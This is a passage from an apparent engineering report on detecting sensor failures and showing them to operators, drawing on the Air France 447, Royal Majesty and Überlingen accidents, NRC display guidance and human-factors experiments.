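These figures treat the images as independent, although successive video images are very similar. Glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate per image means a 10% miss rate for the alert. The paper acknowledges that the images are not independent. It assumes independence to set the requirements, but says tests of the finished system must use realistic sequences.

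The paper also assumes a working, correctly calibrated camera on a steady mount, so its requirements cover only one sensor condition. Its method needs 26,393 independent images to measure the network's error rate in one condition to within 1.2 percentage points, with no more than a one in 1,000 chance of a larger discrepancy. Repeating this for a wet lens, a dirty lens and low sun would bring the total to more than 100,000 images. The method is deliberately conservative, and the paper notes that other methods might need fewer.

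### The time budget

When a fault removes the protection against a hazard, the following must hold:

fault detection + annunciation + human response < time to the hazard

Annunciation brings the fault to the operator's attention, for example with a light or a tone. Response time includes the time to understand the message and the time for the action to take effect.

Suppose a tank gauge sticks 20 minutes before the petrol will overflow. If the computer waits for 10 minutes of unchanged readings before reporting a frozen gauge, the operator has only 10 minutes to notice the message and stop the flow.

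The taxiing aircraft has much less time. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* assumes a maximum speed of 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and a braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The camera has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away. At maximum speed, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect the images, recognise the sign and sound the alert.

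If rain reduced the detection distance to 70 metres, only a quarter of a second would remain. Slowing to 20 knots would increase that to almost three seconds, because the aircraft would cover less ground during the pilot's reaction and stop in a shorter distance. A lower speed limit can therefore make up for a weaker sensor if the crew learn of the problem before they approach the sign. A message about the camera in the last 85 metres would give them only the same few seconds as the alert it replaces, so it makes more sense to test the camera before the aircraft starts to taxi.

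### Choices after an input fails

If the remaining performance still meets the requirement, the system can keep running and notify operators of the failure. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, which contains guidance for reviewing control-room designs, advises keeping operators informed of a loss of redundancy until the spare equipment works again. It calls for an alarm when a degraded system can no longer perform its function.

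When performance falls short, the designer can change the threshold or the voting rule, as in the miss-distance example. This is quick, but operators may stop responding if it produces frequent false alerts.

Restricting the operation, for example by taxiing more slowly, makes the alarm's task easier. A depot with a doubtful gauge could reduce the flow and stop filling well below the usual level, which reduces capacity somewhat but gives the operator more time. A restriction works only if it compensates for the lost information. Slowing down gives a camera more time to detect a sign, but does not help if mud covers the lens.

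An independent backup can replace the lost information, but a second display is not independent if it draws on the same failed sensor. The NRC calls for backups for failures of both displays and control systems. It advises designers to analyse both the backup and the work of switching to it, such as changing from computer-based procedures to paper ones during an emergency. The NRC also warns risk analysts that a system might detect a fault but fail to reconfigure itself, and that built-in diagnostics may find only the faults their designers anticipated.

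Handing the task over to a person is often the next option. If an automatic process drops into manual mode, the NRC wants the display to make clear that manual control is now necessary and to show the steps or the procedure that contains them. However, automation can conceal a fault by compensating for it. An automatic controller might open a valve further and further to make up for a leak, and hand over only when the valve is fully open. The operator would then take charge with the least room to act and no knowledge of how the problem had developed. A notice while the automation was still compensating would have given the operator time to investigate.

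The last option is to stop operating, which is possible for a depot or a reactor but not for an aircraft in flight. When operation must continue, operators may still be able to stop using one source of information. The NRC asks designers to consider whether operators should stop using a graphic display once they detect an instrument failure, since one faulty reading can distort a display that combines many measurements.

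Several of these choices are acceptable only for a limited time, because each exposure adds a small extra risk. American reactor rules, for example, allow 72 hours for many failed channels. Suppose a depot fills a tank twice a day and one delivery in 1,000 would overflow without an alarm. If a fault raises the alarm's miss rate from 2.8% to 19%, the added chance of an overfill is about one in 1,000 over three days and about 11% over a year.

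The time allowed for a repair normally starts when staff discover the fault, but the extra risk starts when the fault occurs. For faults that only a manual test can reveal, the interval between tests therefore matters as much as the repair limit. With a test every 90 days, a fault that occurs at a random time goes unnoticed for 45 days on average, 15 times as long as a three-day repair limit.

### Air France Flight 447

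*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators BEA, describes how the stall warning on Air France Flight 447 stopped when its inputs became invalid, while the aircraft was deep in a stall. The Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air to determine airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell sharply from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls also changed from their normal mode, which prevents a stall, to one without that protection, so the crew then depended on the stall warning.

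The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. It stopped after 54 seconds, just as the captain returned to the cockpit. By then the angle of attack was more than 40° and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

The stall warning relies on angle-of-attack vanes, which need enough airflow to give a valid reading. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system treats the angles as invalid and turns the warning off, mainly to avoid false alerts. On Flight 447, the measured airspeeds fell below 60 knots during the stall, so the stall itself helped to turn off the warning. The crew could not tell from the silence whether the system had no valid data or had detected no stall.

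The same logic then reversed the usual meaning of the warning. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he appears to have reacted by raising the nose again, which made the readings invalid and silenced the warning. Every valid reading of the angle of attack during the rest of the flight was at least 35°.

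It is uncertain how much difference a continuous warning would have made. The crew had not responded correctly to the 54 seconds of warning they did hear. The BEA thinks the warning's repeated starting and stopping may have made the situation much harder for the captain to analyse, but that it was doubtless already too late to recover. It recommended that the European regulator, EASA, require a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

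If the last valid readings showed a stall, the system could keep the warning on until valid readings returned, though this might prolong the warning after a real recovery. It could instead replace the warning with a message that the stall warning was unavailable. Either would be better than silence, because losing a measurement is not evidence that the hazard has gone.

The crew also had little help finding the original fault. Several computers had detected the inconsistent airspeeds, but the messages on the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot remarked that they had lost the speeds, yet the crew never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Reading the rapidly changing messages took time and attention away from flying. The continuous stall warning began only 46 seconds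 after the disconnection. The BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for the underlying fault.

The flight director uses crossbars on the pilots' main display to show them how to steer. The crossbars disappeared when the data became inconsistent and reappeared automatically when the conditions for displaying them returned, whereas the autopilot stayed off until a pilot switched it back on. The BEA thought that the crossbars' return could have made them more credible, and that they may have prompted the copilot to raise the nose during the stall. It recommended reviewing whether the crew should have to re-engage the flight director themselves, which would also prompt them to check its guidance.

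## Carrying sensor status to the operator's display

Detecting a sensor fault does not ensure that the crew learn of it, as Air France Flight 447 showed. The fault status has to accompany the affected measurement through every cable and calculation on the way to the display, and any of these steps can pass on the value without the status.

### How a status travels with a value

Many airliners use a data format called ARINC 429, which encodes each measurement as a 32-bit word. Eight bits identify the quantity, such as airspeed, and most of the rest hold its value. Two bits hold the validity status, which has four possible settings for an ordinary binary number.

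| Bits | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Normal operation | The value is usable |
| 01 | No computed data | The equipment works but can't calculate a reliable value at the moment |
| 00 | Failure warning | The equipment has detected a fault in itself |
| 10 | Functional test | The value comes from a test |

The difference between "no computed data" and "failure warning" is useful to a crew. A vane in too little airflow will give good readings again when the aircraft speeds up, whereas a broken vane will not.

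Many industrial instruments send their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the instrument measures the level in a tank, 4 milliamps means empty and 20 means full. Because even an empty tank produces 4 milliamps, a current of zero indicates a fault, such as a broken wire. An instrument that can test itself may also report a fault by sending a current outside the normal range, commonly 3.6 milliamps or less, or 21 or more. Newer digital instruments send a status with each value, usually some version of good, uncertain or bad, and often send the time of the measurement too.

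"Valid" means that a value has passed the available tests, which may not include a test for the sensor's fault. On Lion Air Flight 610, for example, circuit monitors could not detect that the vane was miscalibrated.

### What a calculated value should inherit

Much of what operators see on a screen is calculated. The NRC gives the example of a tank with no flow meter, where a computer can calculate the inflow from the change in level. Suppose the tank has an area of 500 square metres and the level rises by 1.1 metres an hour. With nothing flowing out, the inflow is 550 cubic metres an hour. If the level gauge then sticks, the calculated inflow falls to zero. The operator sees a steady level and no inflow, and may think each confirms the other, although both come from the same stuck gauge.

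If the computer has marked the level as invalid, it should mark the inflow as invalid too. Other calculations need other rules.

| Calculation | What the result should inherit |
|---|---|
| Sum, difference or rate of change | The worst status among its inputs |
| Vote or middle value of several sensors | "Valid" while enough valid sensors remain, with a note that a spare is missing |
| Last value held, or an estimate | "Estimated", with the time of the last real measurement |
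| Decision to alert | "Unable to tell" if the missing input could change the decision |

The system should also treat a calculated result as being as old as its oldest essential input. A value that combines a reading from two seconds ago with one from 40 seconds ago describes conditions up to 40 seconds old, even if the computer has only just calculated it.

Giving a summary the worst status among its inputs works badly when there are many inputs. If a symbol for the overall state of a plant depends on 50 sensors, and each is independently valid 99.5% of the time, all 50 are valid only 78% of the time. Operators would see the summary marked invalid for more than five hours a day and would probably stop paying attention to the mark. The designer can avoid this by calculating how far the invalid sensors could change the summary, and marking it invalid only if the change would matter.

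Averaging creates the opposite problem by hiding bad inputs. If three gauges read 8.0, 8.1 and 0 metres, their average is 5.4 metres, a believable tank level but far from any of the readings. The NRC recommends range checks partly to keep failed instruments out of such averages.

### How software loses the status

An instrument that reports faults through its current depends on the receiving computer to recognise them. For the 10-metre tank, the computer converts a current *I* in milliamps into a level:

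level = 10 × (*I* − 4) / 16

A current of 12 milliamps gives a reading of 5 metres. A broken wire gives −2.5 metres, which is impossible, so it is good evidence of a fault. But a programmer who doesn't want impossible levels on the screen might replace every negative result with zero. When the wire breaks, the display then shows an empty tank, and the high-level alarm can't sound however full the tank is.

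Another trap is "not a number", or NaN, a special value that many programs use for missing or undefined results. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so ordinary arithmetic carries the problem through to the result, but comparisons do not. Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, the test "is NaN greater than 9?" returns "false", just as it would for a level of 2 metres. An alarm programmed to sound when the level exceeds 9 metres will therefore stay silent when the level is missing, unless the program first checks that the level is valid.

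A status can also disappear between two devices that both work as their makers intended. This happened on a cruise ship in 1995.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

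The cable to the ship's GPS antenna had separated at its connection on the roof of the bridge. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. Wind and current push a ship away from its estimated position, and the error accumulates. An automatic log suggests that the last satellite data arrived about an hour after the ship left port, so it sailed on estimates for some 33 hours. An error of 17 miles in that time corresponds to a drift of only half a knot.

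The receiver had four ways of signalling the change.

| Signal | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm | It ended after one second |
| The letters SOL and DR on the receiver's own small screen | They stayed on, but the watch officers testified that they did not see them |
| A change from "valid" to "invalid" in the data sent to the autopilot | The autopilot did not recognise it |
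| An electronic switch for an external alarm | Nobody had connected an alarm to it |

The autopilot missed the invalid status because two manufacturers had different expectations of how a GPS receiver would report the loss of satellite data. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to keep sending a position and identifying itself as a GPS device, but to change the status to "invalid". STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected the receiver to leave the position blank or stop sending it. The marine data standard of the time allowed more than one way to report bad data. STN Atlas had also been told that Loran-C, a navigation system using radio stations on land, would back up the GPS, but not that the receiver would switch to dead reckoning.

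The autopilot had a check that might have caught the error. It continuously calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than a set distance, 200 metres on that voyage. The check relied on the two positions being independent, but once the cable failed, both were calculated from the ship's heading and speed, so they could agree while the ship drifted away from both. The Loran-C receiver was independent and showed the correct position at the time of the grounding, but the autopilot accepted only one receiver at a time and could not compare Loran-C with GPS.

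The false position also affected how the officers interpreted what they saw. The chief officer took a radar target for the buoy he expected at that spot, although glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. A different buoy stood about 17 miles west of the intended route. The second officer told the master that he had seen the next buoy when he had not, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported lights and later discoloured water ahead, but the second officer took no action.

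The automatic log at the back of the bridge contained clear evidence of the fault. From about 13:12 on the first day until the ship reached Boston, its regular entries showed a speed of 12.7 knots, while the officers' record showed an average of almost 19 knots for most of the voyage. A check for frozen values, or a comparison of the two records, could have revealed the problem within hours.

The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on automation, inadequate training, poor design of the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. A more prominent signal would not have corrected all of these problems, but it would have given each officer a reason to compare the GPS with the Loran-C, which was all they needed to do to find the error.

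### What the American nuclear guidance asks displays to show

The NRC issued some of the most detailed advice on displaying degraded inputs in July 2020, as part of NUREG-0700, its guidelines for reviewing control-room displays. The guidelines help reviewers assess a design and are not legally binding. The NRC published the research behind the advice in December 2025 as NUREG/CR-7264, but much of that research is older, since an earlier draft appeared in 2010. NUREG/CR-7264 draws on standards, incidents and experiments with failed sensors, but describes general knowledge from operating experience with digital systems as limited.

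They ask for a quality mark on each value, such as valid, invalid or unvalidated. A value is unvalidated when the computer can't check it, for example because the second sensor it needs for comparison is out of service. The distinction matters because trained operators can still use an unvalidated value with caution. If a check fails, operators should also be able to call up the individual sensor readings to find which one caused the problem.

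The NRC also wants operators to be able to tell where information comes from. It distinguishes four sources:

- **User-entered:** someone typed the value in.
- **Directly sensed:** a sensor measured it, such as the flow through a meter in a pipe.
- **Derived:** a computer worked out a measurable quantity from other sensors, such as an inflow from a change in level.
- **Synthetic:** a computer combined measurements into something that no sensor can measure, such as the overall status of a safety function.

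How a value was obtained is separate from its quality mark. A dead-reckoning position can be calculated correctly and still be a poor substitute for a satellite position. On the Royal Majesty, a label such as "estimated from heading and speed" on the main displays would have shown what the position was based on and why it would become less accurate.

When an instrument fails, its display should change in an obvious way. For example, the needle of a failed meter might move off the scale. A running clock can show that a screen has not frozen, but the measurements beside it may still be hours old. Displaying the time each measurement was taken would be more informative.

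Designers should also check whether operators could confuse an instrument failure with a real disturbance in the plant. The NRC suggests that mistaking a real disturbance for an instrument failure may be the more important error. If a low coolant reading is marked as faulty because it differs from a model's calculated value, an operator might dismiss the first sign of a leak. "Reading disagrees with calculated value" would be a safer message than "sensor failed", because the test has established only that the two values differ.

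### Functions that people have switched off

A safety function can be unavailable even though every sensor works, because someone has bypassed it for a test or repair. For this case, the American nuclear guide Regulatory Guide 1.47 calls for control room indicators that come on automatically when someone deliberately bypasses a safety system or makes it inoperable. The indicators should also come on if staff disable something the safety system needs, such as a power supply. Because the indicators are automatic, no one has to remember to turn them on.

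The Royal Majesty's officers normally set the ship's depth alarm to sound when there were less than 3 metres of water beneath the keel. In port, they set it to zero so that it would not sound continuously. Investigators found it still at zero after the grounding. In the preceding hour, the ship had crossed shoals that were shallow enough in places to set off the alarm at the 3-metre setting. A visible "depth alarm off" message in open water could have prompted someone to reset it.

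An indicator can still fail to inform operators if it shows the state of the equipment but not which functions they have lost. This was part of the problem in the Zurich control room in 2002.

### The missing conflict warning at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigators (BFU), describes the situation of the Swiss controller responsible for both aircraft.

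The controller's radar system gave two conflict warnings. A visual one normally appeared on the screen two minutes before the aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other, and a spoken one sounded when they reached that distance. That evening, technicians who were reorganising the airspace sectors switched the controller's workstation to a backup radar display, known as fallback mode, which cut off the visual warning. The spoken warning had a separate connection to its own loudspeaker and still worked.

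The controller knew that fallback mode required him to keep aircraft 7 miles apart instead of 5. He did not know that the visual warning was unavailable, and the system did not indicate it. Elsewhere, the BFU writes that he remembered this only later. A written notice mentioned fallback mode but did not explain that it would remove the warning. He and his colleague had not read the notices, and their spoken briefings left out the details.

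| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:13–21:18 | Technicians switch the workstation to fallback mode and disconnect it from the main radar computer |
| 21:23 | The direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres go out of service |
| About 21:33:00 | The visual warning would have appeared |
| 21:33:24 | The control centre in Karlsruhe receives its own conflict warning and begins trying to telephone Zurich, without success |
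| 21:33:49 | Last moment for a normal descent instruction that would have kept the aircraft properly separated |
| 21:34:49 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | Collision-avoidance equipment on board advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:00 | The spoken warning sounds once, and nobody in the control room hears it |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

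The visual warning would have given the controller almost 50 seconds to issue a routine instruction. He was handling a delayed Airbus at a second workstation and struggling with a faulty backup telephone, but the warning would have appeared on both his radar screens. The BFU concluded that he would have had ample time to keep the aircraft separated.

It nevertheless did not list the missing warning as a cause. It instead named the late instruction, the Tupolev crew's decision to follow the controller against the advice of their own equipment, inconsistent rules about that equipment, and staffing that left one controller alone at night. It also judged fallback mode safe enough, because controllers must be able to separate aircraft without the warning. That standard is reasonable for a controller with enough time and colleagues, but the warning is most valuable when someone has already overlooked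 a conflict, as happened here.

Knowing about the loss might also have changed decisions earlier in the evening. The second controller had left to rest at about 21:15, while the technicians were still switching the equipment over. The BFU notes that a controller who knows the warning is missing may plan more conservatively. It recommended that the affected workstation show when the conflict warning has failed or is unavailable, and that the spoken warning continue until the controller acknowledges it.

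### Fire panels, patient monitors and flight decks

Fire alarm systems have long had a separate signal for their own faults. In a common design, the detectors sit on a circuit with a resistor at the far end, so a small current flows all the time. A detector that senses smoke lets more current through, and the panel sounds the fire alarm. If a wire breaks, the current stops and the panel gives a trouble signal, usually an amber light and a sound different from the evacuation alarm. Staff can silence the sound, but the light stays on until someone repairs the fault. Because the current is constant, staff can tell that the circuit is intact when the panel gives neither signal.

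A heart monitor can detect a loose electrode by passing a tiny current through the electrodes on the patient's chest, and it can then report a detached lead. Without this test, the flat line from a loose electrode might look like a stopped heart. IEC 60601-1-8 describes technical alarms for reporting such faults. They can be as urgent as physiological alarms, since a patient who needs constant monitoring is unprotected until a nurse reattaches the lead.

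On a flight deck, a failure flag often replaces the faulty value, like the amber flags on the Lion Air aircraft, so that pilots cannot use it.

| Field | How a fault appears | What the recipient can do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm | A trouble light and a separate sound | Call for a repair and patrol the building | One general light may cover many different faults |
| Patient monitor | A technical alarm, often with the value blanked | Reattach the sensor, usually within minutes | Loose sensors are common, so the alarms are frequent |
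| Flight deck | A flag in place of the value, or a message | Use another instrument | A flag on one value doesn't show which alerts depended on it |

Each design suits what its recipient can do about the fault. A nurse can fix the connection, so a short message identifying the lead may be enough. Pilots can't repair a vane in flight and need to know which other instrument to trust, so a message that identifies the faulty side, such as AOA FAIL, helps them more than AOA DISAGREE.

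### What a useful message contains

The words "fallback mode" described the state of the radar equipment. The Zurich controller would have had to remember which functions came from the main computer to work out how this affected his task. "DR" on the Royal Majesty required a similar deduction about the autopilot's alarm. A better message would give the consequences directly.

| Content | Zurich control room | Royal Majesty |
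|---|---|---|
| What is lost | Connection to the main radar computer | Satellite positions |
| Which alerts are affected | No visual conflict warning | The autopilot's position alarm cannot detect drift |
| What still works | Radar picture and spoken warning | Heading, speed and Loran-C |
| Since when | 21:18 | About 13:11 on 9 June |
| What to do | Keep aircraft 7 miles apart and keep a second controller on duty | Navigate by Loran-C and check the antenna |

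The line about alerts is the easiest for system designers to leave out, because it requires a list of every alert and its inputs. Once that list exists, a computer can generate the line for any failed input. The list also shows which alerts share an input and may therefore fail together.

Listing what still works keeps operators from distrusting the whole system. A controller who learned only that the radar system was degraded might doubt aircraft positions that were accurate. The message should also state any limits of a backup. At Zurich, for example, the spoken warning still worked, but it came only 32 seconds before the collision.

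The time when the failure began matters most if the resulting error grows. At a drift of half a knot, the Royal Majesty's estimated position would have been wrong by about a mile after two hours and by 12 miles after a day. The message "no satellite position for 24 hours" is therefore cause for much more concern than "no satellite position".

A message with all five parts may be too long to read in an emergency. The main display could show only the lost alert and the action, for example "NO VISUAL CONFLICT WARNING: KEEP 7 MILES", with the rest on a second page. For faults that leave very little time to respond, designers have to test whether operators can read and use the message in time.

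### Alarm overload

Operators in many control rooms and hospitals already receive more alarms than they can handle. Fault messages add to the total, and an operator who is busy acknowledging them might miss a real hazard.

The size of this problem depends on how the system generates messages. Suppose a plant has 2,000 sensors, and each develops a fault once every two years. That produces fewer than three messages a day, which operators could easily handle. Now suppose 200 of those sensors share a data link that drops out for a few seconds ten times a day. If the system sends a separate message for each lost sensor, the link adds 2,000 messages a day. Nearly all of the overload then comes from a single link, whose interruptions are too short to matter.

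Grouping the 2,000 messages by cause would reduce them to ten. Waiting a few seconds before reporting a loss might remove most of the ten, if the hazard leaves enough time to wait. With grouping, however, if a minor fault has already turned on a group's light, a later, more serious fault in the same group may not change what the operator sees. Each new fault should therefore make the light flash again or repeat the sound.

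The NRC recommends grading messages by the need for action and sending them to whoever can deal with them, such as maintenance staff. One way to grade a fault is by its effect on the alerts.

| Effect of the fault | Presentation |
|---|---|
| A spare sensor is lost, but the alerts work as before | A mark beside the value and a message to maintenance staff |
| An alert has become slower or less reliable | A caution that stays on the operator's main display |
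| An alert can no longer detect its hazard | An alarm, followed by an indication that stays until the function returns |

How urgently the display should report a sensor fault can depend on the operation under way. A failed high-level gauge doesn't need an alarm while nobody is filling the tank, but it needs one as soon as a delivery begins.

The indication can also change as a loss of signal continues. Before the grounding, the Royal Majesty's officers had often seen the GPS position become unreliable for a few minutes, apparently because of interference or because the ship's own structure blocked the satellites. Each episode produced the same chirps and letters as the later cable failure, and usually set off the autopilot's position alarm as well. The officers had worked out how to keep the radar map steady until the signal returned. The NTSB found no sign of such an episode on the voyage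 that ended in the grounding, so it is uncertain whether this experience affected what the officers noticed. They may understandably have come to treat the warning as routine. A receiver that gave a quiet indication for a short loss and a loud alarm after ten minutes would have distinguished the two cases.

A persistent indication adds no noise, and people who were absent when the fault began can still see it. On the Royal Majesty, the watch changed eight times between the loss of satellite data and the grounding. Only the people on the bridge at the time could have heard the one-second series of chirps, and everyone who came later depended on what they could see.

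The letters SOL and DR stayed on for all those watches, but only on the receiver's small screen. The master checked the ship's progress on the chart and the radar map, which showed the ship on its intended track on each of his three visits to the bridge before the grounding. The warning that the position was only an estimate should have appeared on that map.

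## How operators respond to failed sensors and confidence displays

On the Royal Majesty, one receiver showed the correct position and another showed a wrong one, and nobody compared them. Investigators see only the cases that went wrong, so an accident like this can't show how often trained people overlook a failed sensor. Experiments can vary the fault and the display while keeping the task the same.

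Studies can measure separately whether operators notice a fault, rely less on the affected information, and act correctly. An operator can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. For example, a pilot who notices that the airspeed reading is wrong and stops trusting it still has to work out how to fly without it.

### Nuclear crews with missing and incorrect indications

One of the most realistic experiments used a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway. Kaarstad, Nystad and McDonald reported it in 2019, and the NRC summarises their results. Two nuclear plant crews each worked through five scenarios, one with every instrument working. In the other four, some indications were missing or incorrect during accidents such as a ruptured steam-generator tube, which lets radioactive coolant leak into the steam circuit. Degradation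 was medium in two of these four scenarios and high in the other two.

The crews noticed the failed instruments in most of the scenarios. When they missed a failure, they were concentrating either on parts of the accident that did not depend on the failed indications or on the details of a procedure. They usually noticed a failure because someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, who then checked it against other instruments. Sometimes the clue came from the crew's own actions, such as when they opened a valve and the reading that should have changed stayed the same. A computer makes the same comparison between a reading and a prediction when it calculates a residual.

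Even when crews noticed the failure, in most cases they were confused at first and took longer to deal with the accident, partly because they needed time to identify what was wrong. Crews that did not notice the failure had trouble forming an overall picture of the accident. Failed instruments also led crews to use the wrong procedures.

The operators reported less trust in the interface when it showed incorrect information than when information was missing, probably because people notice a blank at once but may discover a wrong value only after relying on it. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* had earlier found, in two experiments with a simulated industrial process, that operators' trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. The two findings are consistent, since a wrong reading is stronger evidence of incompetence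 than a blank one.

The study had only two crews, so the researchers could analyse the results only qualitatively. Even if the crews had noticed the failure in all eight runs of the four degraded scenarios, and the runs had been independent, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 31%. The study shows how professional crews can miss a failed instrument and how they find one, but not how often they do either.

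A correct diagnosis doesn't prove that the crew noticed the fault, either. The NRC gives the example of the pressurizer, a vessel that controls the pressure of a reactor's coolant, where a low level can indicate a leak. The table shows whether an operator who believes the level sensor will judge the situation correctly.

| Level sensor | Level is actually low | Level is actually normal |
|---|---|---|
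| Accurate | Correct | Correct |
| Failed within the normal range | Incorrect | Correct |
| Failed low | Correct | Incorrect |
| Failed high | Incorrect | Incorrect |

In two of the six cases with a failed sensor, the operator's diagnosis is correct by luck. Scoring only the final diagnosis would count both as successes.

Kim and Seong, whose method the NRC also describes, proposed a way to find the most confusing sensor failures in advance. An analyst uses a plant simulator to generate the patterns of readings that serious accidents and sensor failures would each produce. Any failure whose readings closely resemble those of an accident could mislead operators. Doing this for every display in a modern control room would take a lot of work, so the NRC suggests limiting the analysis to the displays and actions most important to safety.

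### One failed sensor in an integrated graphic

Control-room designers often combine many measurements into one picture, because people recognise a familiar shape faster than they read dozens of gauges. Moray and colleagues tested such a picture for the NRC in the early 1990s. It used 35 sensors to show a plant's Rankine cycle, in which water boils, drives a turbine as steam, condenses and is heated again. A curve joined the sensor values, so a disturbance in the plant changed the curve's shape.

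Undergraduates, graduate students and professional nuclear operators viewed nine recorded scenarios on a desktop computer. The researchers compared the graphic with two more traditional displays, one with linear gauges and one that added a plot of pressure against temperature. In one scenario the steam-generator pressure sensor failed and read zero, and in another the level reading drifted to zero.

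All three groups were generally better at detecting and diagnosing faults with the graphic. However, the researchers noted that when a single sensor failed, the curve became physically meaningless and very hard to interpret, even though the plant was normal. With separate gauges, the other 34 readings would still have been usable. The researchers' point about sensor failure is an observation about the display, because they did not analyse how much the failures affected people's performance.

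The graphic is useful because its curve depends on how the measurements relate to one another, but for the same reason, one wrong measurement can distort the whole curve. A designer could reduce this problem by leaving a gap wherever the computer has detected a failed sensor, though this would not help with undetected faults.

### How a calculated value can hide a sensor fault

Reising and Sanderson tested whether people could tell a failed sensor from a fault in the process itself. Forty-four college students, in four groups of 11, controlled a simulated pasteurisation plant. Two groups used a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. The other two used a functional graphic, which also showed relationships such as the balance between flow into and out of a tank. For each display, one group had a full set of sensors and the other had a minimum set, with the computer calculating the missing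 values.

The group with the functional graphic and full instrumentation did best, and was the only one to diagnose more than half of the faults correctly. The group with the functional graphic and minimum instrumentation did worst, and the groups with the conventional diagram came in between. The experiment shows that the graphic lost most of its advantage when sensors were scarce, but not that it was worse than the diagram, because the difference between the two displays with minimum instrumentation was not statistically significant.

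An example similar to Reising and Sanderson's shows why. Suppose a tank has an area of 500 square metres, and water flows in and out at the same rate of 200 cubic metres an hour, so the level stays constant. The level gauge then starts drifting upwards by 10 centimetres an hour. If the tank has no inflow meter, the computer again has to derive the inflow from the change in level, and the gauge's drift adds 500 × 0.1 = 50 cubic metres an hour to the result.

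| Displayed value | No inflow meter | With an inflow meter |
|---|---|---|
| Change in level | Up 10 cm/h | Up 10 cm/h |
| Inflow | 250 m³/h (calculated) | 200 m³/h (measured) |
| Outflow | 200 m³/h | 200 m³/h |
| Do the values fit together? | Yes | No |

Without the meter, the operator sees a consistent picture of a tank that is filling because more water is entering than leaving. The operator can't detect the fault from the screen, because the level and the inflow both depend on the same gauge.

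The operator's response can make matters worse. Suppose the operator reduces the inflow until the displayed level stops rising. The actual inflow is now 150 cubic metres an hour, and the tank's level is falling by 10 centimetres an hour. The gauge's upward drift exactly offsets this fall, so the display shows a steady level with 200 cubic metres an hour flowing in and out. After ten hours the level is a metre lower than when the operator intervened, even though the operator acted correctly on the information available.

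An inflow meter reveals the contradiction. This gives the operator a reason to investigate before adjusting the valve, although the meter does not identify the faulty sensor.

Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, a doctoral dissertation on a simulated pasteurisation plant, found that sensor failures did not noticeably harm steady control with either a functional graphic or a conventional display, but diagnosis suffered more. When the computer derived the functional graphic's values from distant sensors, the graphic still helped people detect faults and reason about them better than a conventional display did, but their diagnoses were less accurate. A person can therefore notice that something is wrong and keep the process steady without knowing what has failed.

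### Noisy sensors

St-Cyr and Vicente studied noise, which makes a display less precise without making any one reading obviously wrong. Participants in their experiments controlled DURESS II, a simulation in which two streams of water feed two reservoirs. They adjusted valves, pumps and heaters to bring each reservoir to a set temperature and keep enough water in it. One group saw only a physical diagram of the equipment, and the other also saw a functional graphic. The researchers measured how long people took to reach a steady state and how much the controlled values oscillated around their targets.

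| Experiment | Participants | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 20 engineering undergraduates | Varied at random between trials, based on industrial sensors | Both groups took longer and controlled less steadily as noise increased |
| 2005 | 20 students | Industrial level for 60 trials, then multiplied in steps up to 10 over 50 more | Both groups took longer, especially with the functional graphic |
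| 2006 (St-Cyr) | 20 students | Raised on selected sensors only | Only the group with the functional graphic got worse |

In the 2005 experiment, the group with the physical diagram first had worse oscillations as noise increased, but at the two highest noise levels the oscillations returned to their level under ordinary noise. The researchers suspected that participants had changed strategy but had not recorded what strategies they used. Practice may also have helped, because the noise always rose in the same order and participants had completed at least 90 trials by the time it was at its worst.

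The third experiment is the most relevant to partial sensor failure, because usually only one or a few sensors go bad at a time. When noise was low, the group with the functional graphic relied mainly on its patterns for control, while the other group had no such patterns to use. As noise distorted the patterns, the group with the graphic changed its strategy but still performed worse than before.

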